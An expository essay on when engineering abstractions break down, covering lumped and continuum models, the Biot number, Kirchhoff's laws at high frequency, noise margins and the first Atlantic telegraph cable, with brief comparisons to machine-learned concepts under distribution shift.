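# Where lumped, rigid and continuum models fail, and what this shows about the limits of concepts

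## What lumped, rigid and continuum models leave out

An abstraction describes a system using only the few quantities that matter for the question asked. Most engineering calculation relies on abstractions. A circuit designer works with resistors and capacitors instead of electric and magnetic fields, a mechanical engineer treats a solid part as perfectly stiff, and an aerodynamicist treats air as a continuous substance although it consists of molecules. Each simplification holds under conditions that engineers can state, and each has failed when an engineer used it outside them. A concept, whether defined by a person or learned from examples by an AI system, can similarly sort familiar cases well but fail to fit a new one. How closely the two kinds of failure resemble each other is an open question. Engineering is the easier place to start because engineers can usually quantify the conditions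 under which an abstraction holds.

### What each model drops

Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *Introduction and Lumped Circuit Abstraction*, ask what current flows through a light bulb. Solving Maxwell's equations, the laws of electric and magnetic fields, throughout the filament would be hard, so they use an easier method modelled on school mechanics. To find an object's acceleration under a force F, a student divides F by the object's mass m, ignoring its shape, temperature and colour, and the point where the force acts. Similarly, they describe the bulb by one number, its resistance R, and calculate the current as V/R, where V is the voltage across the bulb. This treats the bulb as a lumped element, a part described only by quantities at its terminals, ignoring its inner extent.

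Lumped circuit elements differ in what they leave out. According to a table in *Lumped-Element Abstraction* (Berggren, 2023), the resistor accounts for the current in the conductor but no fields, the capacitor for the electric field but not the magnetic field, and the inductor for the magnetic field but not the electric field. Berggren also points out that an ideal wire usually needs a correction for inductance before it needs one for resistance, contrary to many students' intuition.

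A rigid-body model ignores deformation. Three numbers for position and three for orientation are then enough to locate every part of the body, however many atoms it contains. Robbins's *Lumped Element Model* compares this with the lumped resistor and notes that no solid can be rigid under all circumstances, if only because a push at one end cannot affect the other end faster than light travels. Real parts bend and vibrate long before that limit matters.

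A continuum model leaves out molecules. The University of Cambridge's *Continuum Hypothesis* page notes that there may be no molecule at a given point at a given instant, so "the density at a point" has to mean an average over a small volume around it. NPTEL's course notes, *Introduction and Fundamental Concepts*, explain that too large a volume blurs real variation in the fluid, while in too small a volume the count fluctuates noticeably as molecules enter and leave. A cube of room air one micrometre on a side holds about 25 million molecules, and the count fluctuates by roughly 0.02 per cent. A cube ten nanometres on a side holds about 25, and the count fluctuates by 20 per cent. The continuum model works when a volume can be large enough to keep these fluctuations small without blurring the variation in the fluid.

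Continuum models usually describe lengths far larger than the molecules they ignore. Everyday lengths are hundreds of millions of times molecular size, according to a chapter on continuous matter hosted by Georgia Tech. A large ratio between the sizes or times a model describes and those it ignores is called scale separation. The chapter adds that many different microscopic models could lead to the same large-scale physics. This is why people could do good hydraulics before they knew what water consists of. But if the large-scale equations are the same whatever the molecules are like, we can't tell from the equations alone at what size molecules begin to matter.

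### Good enough for what?

A model's validity regime is the set of conditions under which it gives answers within a stated tolerance for a stated purpose. The definition includes the purpose because a model may answer only some questions about an object. Agarwal and Lang tell their students that a lumped element captures a part's behaviour completely, but "only for the sorts of questions we as EEs would like to ask". They then list demonstrations that fall outside those questions: a resistor that explodes, and a pickle wired up as a circuit element. No voltage-current relation predicts the pickle's light and smell.

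*From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (Ecker, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea more usable by describing a model as an implicit contract. The contract specifies the model's inputs and outputs, the state it retains between interactions, and the rules by which outputs and state evolve. It also includes assumptions, which are the conditions under which the results are accurate, and guarantees, which are the properties the model is meant to preserve. For the resistor, the input is a voltage, the output is a current, there is no state, and the rule is Ohm's law. The assumptions include that the part is small and not too hot. The guarantee covers the current but not whether the part survives.

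Contracts of this sort mostly go unwritten, which Ecker and colleagues see as the danger. A simulation can then be numerically precise but worthless, because the model excludes the phenomenon that determines the outcome. Ohm's law gives a current for any voltage, including one that would destroy the resistor. A wrong answer is a silent failure when nothing in the model's output indicates a problem.

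Asking whether a model is true or false does not help anyone choose between models, because every model omits something and so, read strictly, is false. Ecker and colleagues take the example of a single wire on a chip, which can be modelled as a three-dimensional conductor, a network of resistors and capacitors, a single delay, or an ideal logical connection. The ideal connection is right for checking a truth table but useless for estimating crosstalk between neighbouring wires. Even Maxwell's equations omit something. The ATLAS experiment at CERN reported light scattering off light in collisions of lead ions, an effect absent from classical theory, and no circuit designer has had to change anything as a result. Ecker and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is accurate enough for a specified decision under stated conditions. Once someone has fixed the decision, the tolerance and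 the conditions, measurement can settle the answer, so validity is not a matter of taste.

### One temperature for a ball, but not for a potato

The cooling of a hot object shows how engineers do this with numbers. Kaneko, Le Bris and Patera (2024), in *Certified Lumped Approximations for the Conduction Dunking Problem*, study a body at uniform temperature that someone plunges into a fluid at another temperature. A full treatment solves the heat equation at every point of the body. The lumped model gives the whole body a single temperature T and balances the heat it holds against the heat crossing its surface:

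ρcV dT/dt = −hA(T − T∞)

Here ρ is the density, c the specific heat, V the volume, A the surface area and T∞ the temperature of the fluid far away. The heat transfer coefficient h measures how readily heat passes between the surface and the fluid. The temperature difference decays exponentially, shrinking by a factor of e in every time interval ρcL/h, where L = V/A.

When is one temperature enough? Heat should even out inside the body much faster than it crosses the surface. Spreading over a distance L takes a time of about ρcL²/k, where k is the thermal conductivity. Divide this by the crossing time ρcL/h, and the density and specific heat cancel:

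Bi = hL/k

The Biot number is a dimensionless ratio that engineers use to judge whether they can neglect temperature differences inside a body. Thermopedia describes it as the body's internal resistance to heat flow divided by the resistance at its surface, and gives the usual limit as 0.1. Below that limit, assuming a uniform temperature introduces an error of less than 5 per cent in plates, cylinders and spheres.

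The table compares a steel ball 10 mm across with a potato 10 cm across in boiling water, treating the potato as a sphere. The times are based on densities and specific heats from worked problems in a solutions manual published by McGraw-Hill (2008), with an engine valve's values used for the ball and a tomato's for the potato. The potato's conductivity of 0.5 lies between the manual's figures for a tomato (0.59) and a rib of beef (0.45).

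| | Steel ball | Potato |
|---|---|---|
| h (W/m²·K) | 100 | 1000 |
| L = V/A | 1.7 mm | 17 mm |
| k (W/m·K) | 40 | 0.5 |
| Time for heat to spread inside, ρcL²/k | 0.24 s | 37 min |
| Time for heat to cross the surface, ρcL/h | 57 s | 66 s |
| Bi | 0.004 | 33 |

One temperature is enough to describe the ball, but not the potato. Starting from 20 °C, the lumped formula puts the whole potato at 99 °C after five minutes, when the centre would hardly have begun to warm. This error can't be detected from the formula alone, because whether the model applies depends on the conductivity k, which the model leaves out. To check whether it applies, the user has to take k from the more detailed description that the lumped model replaced. This fits Robbins's rule of thumb that one should understand components one level deeper than the design at hand requires.

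Whether the ball passes also depends on the tolerance and the question. For a uniform sphere, earlier work by Gockenbach and Schmidtke, which Kaneko and colleagues extend to other shapes, bounds the error in the average temperature at about (3/5)Bi/e of the initial difference between the sphere and its surroundings. That is 2.2 per cent at the limit of 0.1, and 0.09 per cent for the ball. If the ball starts 400 degrees above its surroundings, the error is at most about 0.4 of a degree, which is acceptable for most purposes but too large for a few. An engineer worried about cracking, however, needs the temperature difference between the inside and the surface. The lumped model always puts this at zero because it has only one temperature. A corrected formula in the same paper puts it at about 0.25 per cent of the ball's remaining difference from its surroundings, or one degree when that difference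 is 400 degrees.

### Sufficient, necessary, or made to hold

A limit such as Bi < 0.1 does not separate all the cases where a model works from those where it fails. A condition is sufficient to derive a model if it lets someone prove, from a deeper theory, that the model's error will be small. A condition is necessary for the model to work if the model fails without it. People easily infer one from the other, but the cooling problem provides a counterexample in each direction.

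In one problem in the McGraw-Hill manual, a glass of cold milk is stirred while it warms in a pan of hot water. The milk's Biot number is 2.1, about twenty times the limit for the lumped model, but the solution still uses that model and finds that the milk warms in about six minutes. The Biot number compares heat transfer at the surface with conduction inside, so it doesn't account for stirring, which also evens out the temperature. The lumped model can therefore apply even when the Biot number isn't small.

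The usual limit of 0.1 is also not sufficient for every shape, and textbooks that give it tend to add the word "usually". Kaneko and colleagues computed the cooling of a thin right triangle with legs in the ratio 16 to 1, like the cross-section of a long wedge. At a Biot number of only 0.015, the lumped model's largest error was 7.5 per cent of the initial temperature difference. Thin regions add a lot of surface and little volume, so they reduce L, but most of the heat still has to escape from the thick part. To correct for this, the paper multiplies Bi by a shape factor, which is 3/5 for a sphere and 161 for this triangle. The triangle's corrected number is about 2.4, which is not small.

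Physicists are arguing over the same distinction in fluid dynamics. The standard derivation of the fluid equations requires the mean free path, the average distance a particle travels between collisions, to be much smaller than the system. The ratio of the two is the Knudsen number. *Relativistic Fluid Dynamics In and Out of Equilibrium* (2017) calls requirements of this kind the long-standing de facto standard, but reports mounting evidence that the equations work even when they are not met. *Fluid Dynamics far from Local Equilibrium* (2017) gives the example of proton collisions, where conditions change steeply over tiny distances and simple fluid equations still match the data. It proposes that the equations still work because the series behind the derivation, although it diverges, can be resummed to give a well-defined solution even for steep gradients.

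By contrast, *Gradient corrections to the local-equilibrium energy-momentum tensor in the Zubarev approach* (2025) finds that energy density or pressure can come out negative when the particles' thermal wavelength is no longer small compared with the distance over which the system varies, and concludes that fluid dynamics no longer applies there. This result concerns the thermal wavelength, while the collision results concern the mean free path, so both may be correct. If the collision results hold up, fluid dynamics does not always require a small mean free path. But they do not show how large the mean free path can be before the equations become unreliable in a case no one has measured.

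Engineers can also arrange matters so that the condition holds. The current through a bulb is a single number only if no charge builds up in the filament. The voltage across it is a single number only if no changing magnetic flux passes through the space outside the elements. Neither condition is a law of nature. Agarwal and Lang call them self-imposed constraints, and a later version of the lecture on edX has the line "We're engineers! So, let's make it true!" Under these constraints, Maxwell's equations reduce to the simple algebra of Kirchhoff's circuit laws.

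A design discipline is a rule that designers impose on what they build so that an abstraction stays true of it. Ecker and colleagues describe a stack of them in digital chips. When a gate outputs a "low" voltage, it must be below the highest value that the next gate will accept as low, and this margin absorbs noise. The clock must tick slowly enough for every signal to settle before the next tick. Designers who follow both rules can think in zeros, ones and clock cycles, even though the voltages vary continuously. If a signal arrives late, the abstraction fails, and the chip may store the wrong value. Ecker and colleagues also give small size relative to wavelength as "a common sufficient condition" for lumping, and a designer can make this a discipline too by keeping the parts small. The person stirring the milk is doing much the same. A discipline supports the abstraction only for things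 whose makers followed it.

### Concepts that come from examples

A machine-learning system acquires its abstractions without anyone deriving them. Suppose a packing firm wants a program that sorts photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe. It collects several thousand photographs that people have labelled, called the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The rule the network then applies is its learned concept of ripeness. That rule may depend on colour, on size, or on the lighting in the shed where the ripe tomatoes were photographed. If the firm switches to a variety that stays green when ripe, the new photographs are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the change is called a distribution shift. The network will still label the new tomatoes, but its makers know only how well it did on photographs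 like the old ones. They have no equivalent of h, L and k to look up beforehand to check whether they can rely on it for the new ones.

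## Circuit laws at high frequency

By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a junction add up to zero, and by his voltage law, so do the voltages around a closed loop. Both laws can be derived from Maxwell's equations, and the derivation shows which effects have to be small, so circuit designers can work out beforehand where the laws should hold. Both can fail in ordinary circuits, at high frequency and for other reasons.

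### Deriving the two laws

Chew and Jiao (2019), in *ECE 604, Lecture 24*, derive the current law from the conservation of charge. Draw a closed surface around a junction, let currents I₁, I₂ and so on flow in through it, and let q be the net charge inside. Then

I₁ + I₂ + … = dq/dt

The first assumption is that no net charge builds up inside a closed surface, so dq/dt is zero and the currents through the surface add up to zero. For a surface around a whole element, this means that the current entering one terminal equals the current leaving the other. A capacitor meets this condition although it stores charge, because its two plates hold equal and opposite amounts. A surface around one plate alone would enclose a growing charge.

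The voltage law comes from Faraday's law of induction:

∮ E·dl = −dΦ/dt

The left side adds up the electric field E along a closed path, and Φ is the magnetic flux through that path. The second assumption is that this flux does not change. The sum around the loop is then zero, so any two routes between the same two points give the same voltage. Each point can therefore have a single potential, and the potential differences around a loop cancel.

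Kirchhoff's voltage law assumes that no changing magnetic flux passes through the circuit loop, but inductors work by changing flux. Chew and Jiao therefore choose a loop that crosses the gap between the inductor's terminals and avoids the coil, so it encloses none of the coil's flux. A second loop runs through the coil's wire and back across the gap. The electric field inside a good conductor is almost zero, so the whole induced voltage appears across the gap and equals L dI/dt, where L is the inductance. The changing flux is then treated as part of the inductor, and the rest of the circuit can be analysed without it.

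The third assumption is that signals change slowly compared with the time they take to cross the circuit. A change at one end of a wire of length ℓ reaches the other end after a delay ℓ/v, where v is the signal speed. During the delay more current can enter the wire than leaves it, so charge builds up along the wire and the first assumption fails. Kruger (2019), in *The Three Quasi-Static Limits of the Maxwell Equations*, credits John Carson with an early derivation of the circuit laws, from 1927, that started from potentials including the delay. Carson had to assume that the circuit was small compared with a wavelength and that it radiated very little. Kruger puts "laws" in quotation marks because they depend on so many assumptions. The edX lecture similarly warns beginners that the voltage law is "not true everywhere" and holds only in the simplified setting the course uses.

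### Two voltmeters on the same two points

Changing magnetic flux can make the voltage law fail even in a circuit small enough to hold in one hand. Robert Romer discussed a demonstration of this in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1982, and Walter Lewin later performed it in his physics lectures at MIT. Lewin's handout, translated into Turkish as *Korunumlu Olmayan Alanlar* (2002), works through the calculation.

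A loop consists of a 100-ohm resistor on the left and a 900-ohm resistor on the right, joined at points A and D. A changing magnetic field through the middle of the loop induces 1 V around it, which drives a current of 1 V / 1000 Ω = 1 mA. Two identical voltmeters sit on either side of the loop, one to the left and one to the right, each with its positive lead on A and its negative lead on D.

The left meter, its leads and the 100-ohm resistor form a closed path with no changing flux through it. The voltage law holds on that path, so the meter reads 1 mA × 100 Ω = 0.1 V. The same reasoning gives a magnitude of 1 mA × 900 Ω = 0.9 V on the right, but the right meter reads −0.9 V because the current flows from A to D on the left and from D to A on the right. The two readings differ by 1 V, which is the induced voltage. The meters hardly disturb the circuit, since each has a resistance of ten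 million ohms and draws less than a ten-thousandth of the loop's current. With resistors of 5 and 45 ohms, the current would be twenty times larger but the readings would be the same.

*Symmetry and Voltmeters* (2021) uses symmetry, rather than Faraday's law, to show that two voltmeters in the same circuit can read differently. It considers two equal resistors in a ring around a long coil, with identical meters on either side. Rotating the whole apparatus half a turn about the coil's axis leaves the coil looking the same but puts each meter in the other's place with its leads reversed. The readings must therefore be equal and opposite, so they differ unless both are zero.

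Belcher (2018), in *Kirchhoff's Voltage Law (KVL) and Faraday's Law*, explains how charge evens out the current around the loop. At first the induced field is the same all the way round, and it drives far more current through the wires than through the resistors. Charge builds up where the wires meet the resistors, and its field opposes the induced field in the wires and adds to it in the resistors. The buildup continues until the current is equal everywhere. Belcher also compares the theory with measurements that Mehdi Sadaghdar filmed using resistors of 1,000 and 10,000 ohms. With the meter on the 1,000-ohm resistor's side, Sadaghdar got a small negative reading. When he moved the meter to the other side, leaving its terminals on the same two points, he got a much larger positive reading.

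The usual reply is that the circuit diagram lacks an element. Test & Measurement Tips describes the same two resistors with a 1 V battery, where meters across them read 0.1 V and 0.9 V, as expected. A 1 V source added to the loop can represent the induction in the same way. It has to go in the wire at A, between the points where the two meters connect. The resistors then drop 0.1 V and 0.9 V, the voltage law holds, and the diagram predicts both readings. But A has become two points 1 V apart, although only a short piece of wire with no resistance joins them.

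This works because the flux is confined to the middle of the loop, so every path encloses either all of it or none. If the field also filled the space where the meter leads run, the size of the source would depend on the position of the leads. Lewin's handout illustrates this indirectly with an exercise in which one lead goes around the loop once before connecting, and then a hundred times. Each turn changes the reading by another volt.

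Everyone in the dispute accepts the readings, but they disagree about what "the voltage between A and D" should mean. Lewin adds up the whole electric field along a path, which gives two answers depending on the path, and in his handout he advises against the term "potential difference" in such cases. Another definition counts only the field due to charges, which gives the same answer along every path. Suppose the loop is a circle centred on the flux, with A and D on opposite sides, so that induction contributes 0.5 V to each half. Removing that contribution leaves −0.4 V by either route, which neither meter shows. Belcher accepts that the voltage law holds under a third convention, found in Feynman's lectures, that assigns an inductor the voltage L dI/dt even though the field along its wire is zero. Electronic Design's *When Kirchhoff's Law Doesn't Work* concludes that "it's all in the definitions",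 and cites Kirk McDonald of Princeton for the point that Kirchhoff never applied his laws to circuits that vary in time.

That seems right about the law's name, but an engineer who assumes that two points always have one voltage between them will still predict one of the readings wrongly, by a volt. Neither meter alone would reveal the error, because each gives a steady, plausible reading. People who know about the effect can use it. Analog Devices' *Position Sensor Exploits Faraday's Law* starts from a similar loop, with resistors of 1,000 and 3,000 ohms, in which the reading depends on where the meter's wires run.

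### Low frequency covers more than one regime

Low frequency alone does not guarantee that Kirchhoff's laws hold. They can fail in the two-voltmeter loop even when the field changes millions of times more slowly than a signal crosses the loop, which takes well under a nanosecond.

Kruger measures slowness by β = L/(cT), where L is the size of the system, T is the time over which things change, and c is the speed of light. In Maxwell's equations, a changing magnetic field produces an electric field (induction), and a changing electric field produces a magnetic field as a current would, so physicists call the second term the displacement current. When β is small, waves drop out of the equations, but one of these two effects can remain, and which one depends on whether charges or currents dominate.

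| Regime | Effect of change that remains | Voltage between two points | Net charge can build up? | Typical circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | Displacement current | One value | Yes | Resistor and capacitor |
| Magnetic | Induction | Depends on the path | No | Resistor and inductor |
| Darwin | Induction, and the displacement current due to charges | Depends on the path | Yes | Parts that mix all three kinds of element |
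| Static | Neither | One value | No | Steady current |

The two-voltmeter loop belongs to the magnetic regime. The Darwin approximation, which Charles Galton Darwin introduced in 1920 to study moving particles, keeps both capacitive and inductive effects but excludes waves. Both of Kirchhoff's laws follow without further assumptions only in the static regime. In the electric and magnetic regimes, engineers recover them by treating the stored charge as confined to capacitors and the changing flux as confined to inductors.

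A material's resistivity η helps determine which regime applies. Kruger compares the time light takes to cross an object of size L, L/c, with the time charge takes to spread out, ε₀η, and the time a magnetic field takes to diffuse into a conductor, μ₀L²/η, where c is the speed of light and ε₀ and μ₀ are the electric and magnetic constants. The charge and magnetic times multiply to (L/c)², so only one of them can be longer than the travel time L/c. Good conductors therefore tend towards the magnetic regime and poor ones towards the electric. For a copper bar 1 cm thick, the travel time is about 0.03 nanoseconds and the magnetic time about 7 milliseconds. Mains current at 60 Hz repeats every 17 milliseconds, which is close enough to the magnetic time for induction to matter inside the bar, even though the bar is only two billionths of a wavelength thick.

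Physicists have also confused these regimes. Kruger notes that a widely used undergraduate textbook by David Griffiths presents the magnetic limit as *the* quasi-static limit. He also reports that Michel Le Bellac and Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond, who set out the electric and magnetic limits in 1973, found incorrect low-speed rules for transforming fields in Purcell's textbook and in Landau and Lifshitz's.

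### Redefining current

When charge builds up, the current law fails. Eisenberg (2025), in *Kirchhoff's Current Law*, proposes to repair it by changing what counts as current. He starts from the Maxwell–Ampère law, written here for an ideal insulating material of permittivity ε:

curl B = μ₀(J + ε ∂E/∂t)

In the Ampère–Maxwell law, the curl of the magnetic field B is proportional to the sum of J, the current density carried by moving charges, and the displacement current density, which is proportional to the rate of change of the electric field. The divergence of a curl is always zero, so as much of this total current enters any region as leaves it at every instant. If charge piles up on a wire, the electric field around it grows, and the displacement current leaving through the surrounding space exactly balances the excess current that came in. Maxwell called the sum of the two currents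 the "true" current.

Eisenberg re-examines Kirchhoff's law because circuits have become much faster. The law dates from telegraphs that switched in a tenth of a second, and computer circuits now switch in about a tenth of a nanosecond. Every resistor also has some stray capacitance, which Eisenberg conservatively puts at 10 picofarads. With a resistance of 10,000 to 100,000 ohms, this gives a charging time of 100 nanoseconds to 1 microsecond, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the switching time. The displacement current is then too large to ignore. Engineers account for it by adding capacitors and inductors to the circuit diagram that are not on the actual board. Eisenberg objects that different people will choose different values and places for them, and describes the practice as "black magic", a phrase from a textbook title.

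Redefining current is mathematically sound, but using the exact law requires knowing how the electric field changes in the space around the wires, which the lumped model left out. In practice, Eisenberg suggests using a setting in circuit-simulation software that gives each component a parallel capacitance. This looks much like the added elements he criticises, although he would reserve further additions for the layout and imperfections of the real parts. Chew and Jiao point out that ordinary circuit theory already includes displacement current inside its capacitors. Redefining current also doesn't help the voltage law, because it doesn't address changing magnetic flux. Eisenberg leaves open when a circuit is a suitable idealisation.

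### Length over wavelength

Whether travel time matters depends on the ratio of the conductor's length to the signal's wavelength. A signal of frequency f and speed v has a wavelength λ = v/f, so for a conductor of length ℓ the ratio is ℓ/λ, which equals the travel time divided by the signal's period. Signals travel at about half the speed of light, or 150,000 km/s, on a circuit board and at nearly the full speed of light on an overhead power line.

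| | 10 cm track, 1 MHz | 10 cm track, 1 GHz | 500 km power line, 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 150 m | 15 cm | 5,000 km |
| ℓ/λ | 0.0007 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| Phase lag between the ends | 0.24° | 240° | 36° |
| Largest difference between the ends | 0.4% | 173% | 62% |

The last row assumes a single wave travelling one way, and gives the largest difference between the two ends at one instant as a percentage of the wave's peak. A lumped wire has the same current throughout, so this difference directly measures the error. The lumped model works for the track at 1 MHz but is useless for the same track at 1 GHz. It is also inaccurate for the power line, even at 60 Hz and a ratio of only 0.1, because the wave at one end lags the wave at the other by a tenth of a cycle. Engineers treat lines like this with the telegraph equation, which follows voltage and current along the length.

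Whether a track is long for a digital signal depends on how quickly the voltage switches, not how often. A signal moves only 1.5 cm along a board in a tenth of a nanosecond, so a 10 cm track is long for a voltage that switches in that time, even if the clock ticks once a second. Distances inside a chip are much smaller. Chew and Jiao give a wavelength of 10 cm at 3 GHz and component sizes in nanometres, so lumped models still work for most components. Delays matter more in the package around the chip.

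### When a capacitor acts as an inductor

A part can be small compared with the wavelength and still not behave like the circuit element it is labelled as. Current in any piece of metal produces a magnetic field, and the energy in that field gives the metal some inductance. Berggren warns that a carelessly designed wire a few centimetres long can have volts induced across it at frequencies well below those of FM radio.

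Take a capacitor of 100 nanofarads whose leads and plates add 1 nanohenry of stray inductance in series. A capacitor's opposition to alternating current, 1/(2πfC), falls as the frequency rises. An inductor's, 2πfL, grows. The two effects oppose each other and cancel at

f = 1/(2π√(LC)) = 1/(2π√(10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 16 MHz

Above this self-resonant frequency the part behaves as an inductor, so its impedance rises with frequency. At 100 MHz an ideal 100-nanofarad capacitor would have an impedance of 0.016 ohms. The real one has about 0.61 ohms, nearly forty times as much. Designers place capacitors like this across a chip's power supply to short out high-frequency noise, and the rising impedance makes them less effective at higher frequencies.

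At 16 MHz the wavelength in air is about 19 metres, and the capacitor is perhaps two millimetres long. The condition for lumping holds with a factor of thousands to spare, so checking ℓ/λ would not have revealed the problem. The lumped abstraction was fine, but the choice of element was wrong. A capacitor, an inductor and a small resistor in series describe the part well at these frequencies.

### Lumped models fitted to larger devices

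Engineers can also keep using circuit diagrams for devices that are not small. Chew and Jiao note that a chain of inductors and capacitors can carry a wave, so a network of lumped parts can model something spread out in space. Engineers get the component values by simulating the fields in the device.

Smitham and Houck (2024), in *Reciprocal lumped-element superconducting circuits*, derive lumped circuits for superconducting quantum devices. They first run an electromagnetic simulation of the layout to find the voltages and currents at the device's terminals over a range of frequencies. They then construct a network of capacitors and inductors whose response matches the simulated one exactly. Its connections follow the loops and islands of metal in the layout, and extra pairs of inductors and capacitors reproduce the device's resonances. The method treats the tunnelling elements, which are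 nonlinear, separately. Physicists need such a circuit because quantum theory is much easier to apply to a short list of fluxes and charges than to a continuous field.

Here "lumped" means that a few variables are enough, and no longer that the device is small. The method assumes that the device loses no energy and responds the same way in both directions between any two terminals. A real layout has resonances at higher and higher frequencies, so a finite network can match it only up to some limit, which no ratio of lengths gives in advance. The engineer has to know what range the simulation covered, and so is more like someone using a learned model than someone checking a Biot number.

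### Noise margins

Digital designers rely instead on the noise margin between one gate's output and the next gate's input, which Ecker and colleagues define with four voltages. A gate's low output is at most V_OL and its high output is at least V_OH. The next gate accepts any input up to V_IL as low and any input of V_IH or more as high. The noise margin is V_IL − V_OL for low signals and V_OH − V_IH for high ones.

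TTL, an old 5-volt family of logic chips, has typical values of V_OL = 0.4 V, V_IL = 0.8 V, V_IH = 2.0 V and V_OH = 2.4 V, so both noise margins are 0.4 V. Suppose a gate outputs a low signal at 0.4 V and the wire picks up 0.3 V of noise. The next gate receives 0.7 V, accepts it as low, and produces an output within the guaranteed limits again. Engineers call this restoring logic because each gate removes the noise it receives. If each stage copied its input voltage instead, the noise from five such wires could add up to 1.5 V, and the signal would arrive at 1.9 V, well above the 0.8 V limit for a low input. With restoring gates, the noise does not accumulate, however long the chain is.

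The margin also absorbs some of the errors described above. A wire about a centimetre long has roughly 10 nanohenries of inductance. A current change of 10 milliamps in a nanosecond therefore induces 0.1 V, and the digital description remains correct even though the ideal-wire model fails. A change of 40 milliamps in the same time induces 0.4 V, which is the entire margin. A program that finds circuits by search may not be constrained to keep within such limits.

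A TTL input between 0.8 V and 2.0 V is not guaranteed to register as either a 0 or a 1. Ecker and colleagues explain that simulators use the value X for an unknown or invalid signal, so that the software does not silently treat it as a 0 or a 1. Few abstractions have a symbol for the cases they do not cover. But a simulator that works only with logic values does not calculate the noise on a wire, so it cannot determine when noise should produce an X. The chip itself has no X, so a real gate given an input of 1.0 V will output some voltage, and the next gate will respond to it.

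## Long wires, from the Atlantic cable to the microchip

Comparing a wire's length with the wavelength works only if signals travel along the wire as waves. A sharp pulse sent into one end of the first Atlantic telegraph cable came out of the other blurred over seconds, even though the cable was short by that test. It was about 2,000 miles (3,200 km) long, while a wave moving at half the speed of light and repeating once a second is about 150,000 km long. Before the cable was made, William Thomson, a Glasgow professor who later became Lord Kelvin, argued in print with Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, about how bad the blurring would be. Whitehouse's measurements seemed to refute Thomson's equation. Hunt (2020), in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, follows the dispute through letters, company minutes and later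 testimony.

### The law of squares

An overhead telegraph line is a bare wire on poles and stores very little charge. A submarine cable has a copper core inside a sleeve of gutta-percha, a rubber-like tree gum, with seawater outside. Hunt's earlier article, *Lord Cable* (2004), compares the cable to a long tubular capacitor. The battery has to charge this capacitor before a steady current can flow, and telegraphers called the resulting lag and blurring "retardation".

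Thomson worked out the consequences in a letter of October 1854 to the physicist George Stokes, which appeared the next year in *The Theory of the Electric Telegraph*. In modern symbols, let R and C be the resistance and capacitance of each unit of length, and let u and i be the voltage and current at distance x along the wire. Over a short piece Δx, the voltage drops because of resistance, and some of the current stays behind to charge the piece:

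u(x) − u(x + Δx) = R i Δx

i(x) − i(x + Δx) = C (∂u/∂t) Δx

Dividing both equations by Δx, letting Δx shrink to zero, and eliminating i gives

∂²u/∂x² = RC ∂u/∂t

This is the diffusion equation, which Joseph Fourier had already solved for heat moving along a rod, so Thomson could use Fourier's solutions. He stated two of his assumptions, that the insulation was perfect and that the water kept the outside of the gutta-percha at zero voltage. He warned that the second might not hold for a closely coiled cable.

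Measuring distance as a fraction of the cable's length ℓ, and time as a multiple of RCℓ², makes the equation the same for every cable. RCℓ² is the total resistance Rℓ multiplied by the total capacitance Cℓ, both proportional to length. A cable six times as long therefore has thirty-six times the delay, a relation known as the law of squares.

The equation gives no definite moment when the signal arrives. When an operator connects a battery and keeps it connected, the current at the far end begins to rise immediately, but at first the rise is too small to detect. If the far end is earthed, the current reaches 1 per cent of its final value after about 0.04 RCℓ², half after 0.14 RCℓ² and 90 per cent after 0.30 RCℓ². All three times follow the law of squares, but an instrument that responds at 1 per cent registers the signal in less than a third of the time taken by one that responds at half.

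In September 1855 Thomson applied the law to a 300-mile line under the Black Sea, between Varna and Balaklava, which carried at most five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long and therefore thirty-six times as slow, carrying about one word every seven minutes. Matching the Black Sea speed would require a cable six times as thick, with thirty-six times as much copper and gutta-percha per mile. Either way, the project looked commercially hopeless.

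### Whitehouse's measurements

Whitehouse replied in an August 1856 paper, calling the law "a fiction of the schools". He had experimented on cables awaiting shipment, each containing several separately insulated wires, which gave him long circuits without a long cable. Sensitive relays at the far end marked a moving paper tape, and he defined retardation as the time before a detectable current appeared there.

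The table compares his delays with two predictions, both calculated from his shortest length.

| Length of wire | Measured delay | If proportional to length | If proportional to length squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 miles | 0.08 s | | |
| 498 miles | 0.79 s | 0.48 s | 2.9 s |
| 1,020 miles | 1.42 s | 0.98 s | 12.1 s |

If we start from the delay at 498 miles instead, the law of squares gives 3.3 seconds at 1,020 miles, still more than twice what Whitehouse found. Between those two lengths, the measured delay grew by a factor of 1.8 while the length slightly more than doubled, so the delay grew less than proportionally.

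Whitehouse regarded a second experiment as decisive. He counted how many distinct pulses a wire could carry in a given time, then doubled its length from 500 miles to just over 1,000. The count fell from 350 to 270. It would have fallen below 90 under the law of squares, and to about 175 under simple proportion. In a third test he sent the current through three of the insulated wires at once, to imitate a thicker conductor, and the delay nearly doubled.

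Thomson's first response was weak. He insisted that all of Whitehouse's results agreed with his own theory but admitted he could not yet say how. Whitehouse then sent him a detailed account of the experiments, and Thomson published a longer reply in November.

### What counted as delay

Thomson replied that the law of squares applies only to certain combinations of signal and detector. An experimenter's results depend on the signal sent and on what the receiving instrument responds to. Whitehouse's batteries varied in strength, his relays had limited sensitivity, and the relay coils had inductance. Thomson said the measurements matched the theory once these factors were taken into account.

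A slow relay could not have explained the figures by itself. If every reading included the same instrument lag, fitting the law of squares to the two shorter lengths would give a lag of 0.06 seconds and predict a delay of 3.1 seconds at 1,020 miles. Whitehouse measured 1.42 seconds. The batteries and the relays' sensitivity would have had to account for the rest of the difference. Thomson's explanation was plausible, but testing it required an experiment that did not depend on one relay's threshold.

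Fleeming Jenkin, a cable engineer, made such experiments in 1859 and described them in *Experimental Researches on the Transmission of Electric Signals Through Submarine Cables* (1862). He used Thomson's new mirror galvanometer, in which a tiny magnet carries a mirror that throws a spot of light onto a scale. The moving parts weighed so little that the spot followed the current as it changed. Through 2,168 nautical miles of cable made for the Red Sea, the current reached 38 per cent of its maximum after 4 seconds, 77 per cent after 8, 92 per cent after 15 and the maximum itself after about 50. Jenkin remarked that earlier instruments had each registered only one point of this process, so their users' conclusions varied with the instrument.

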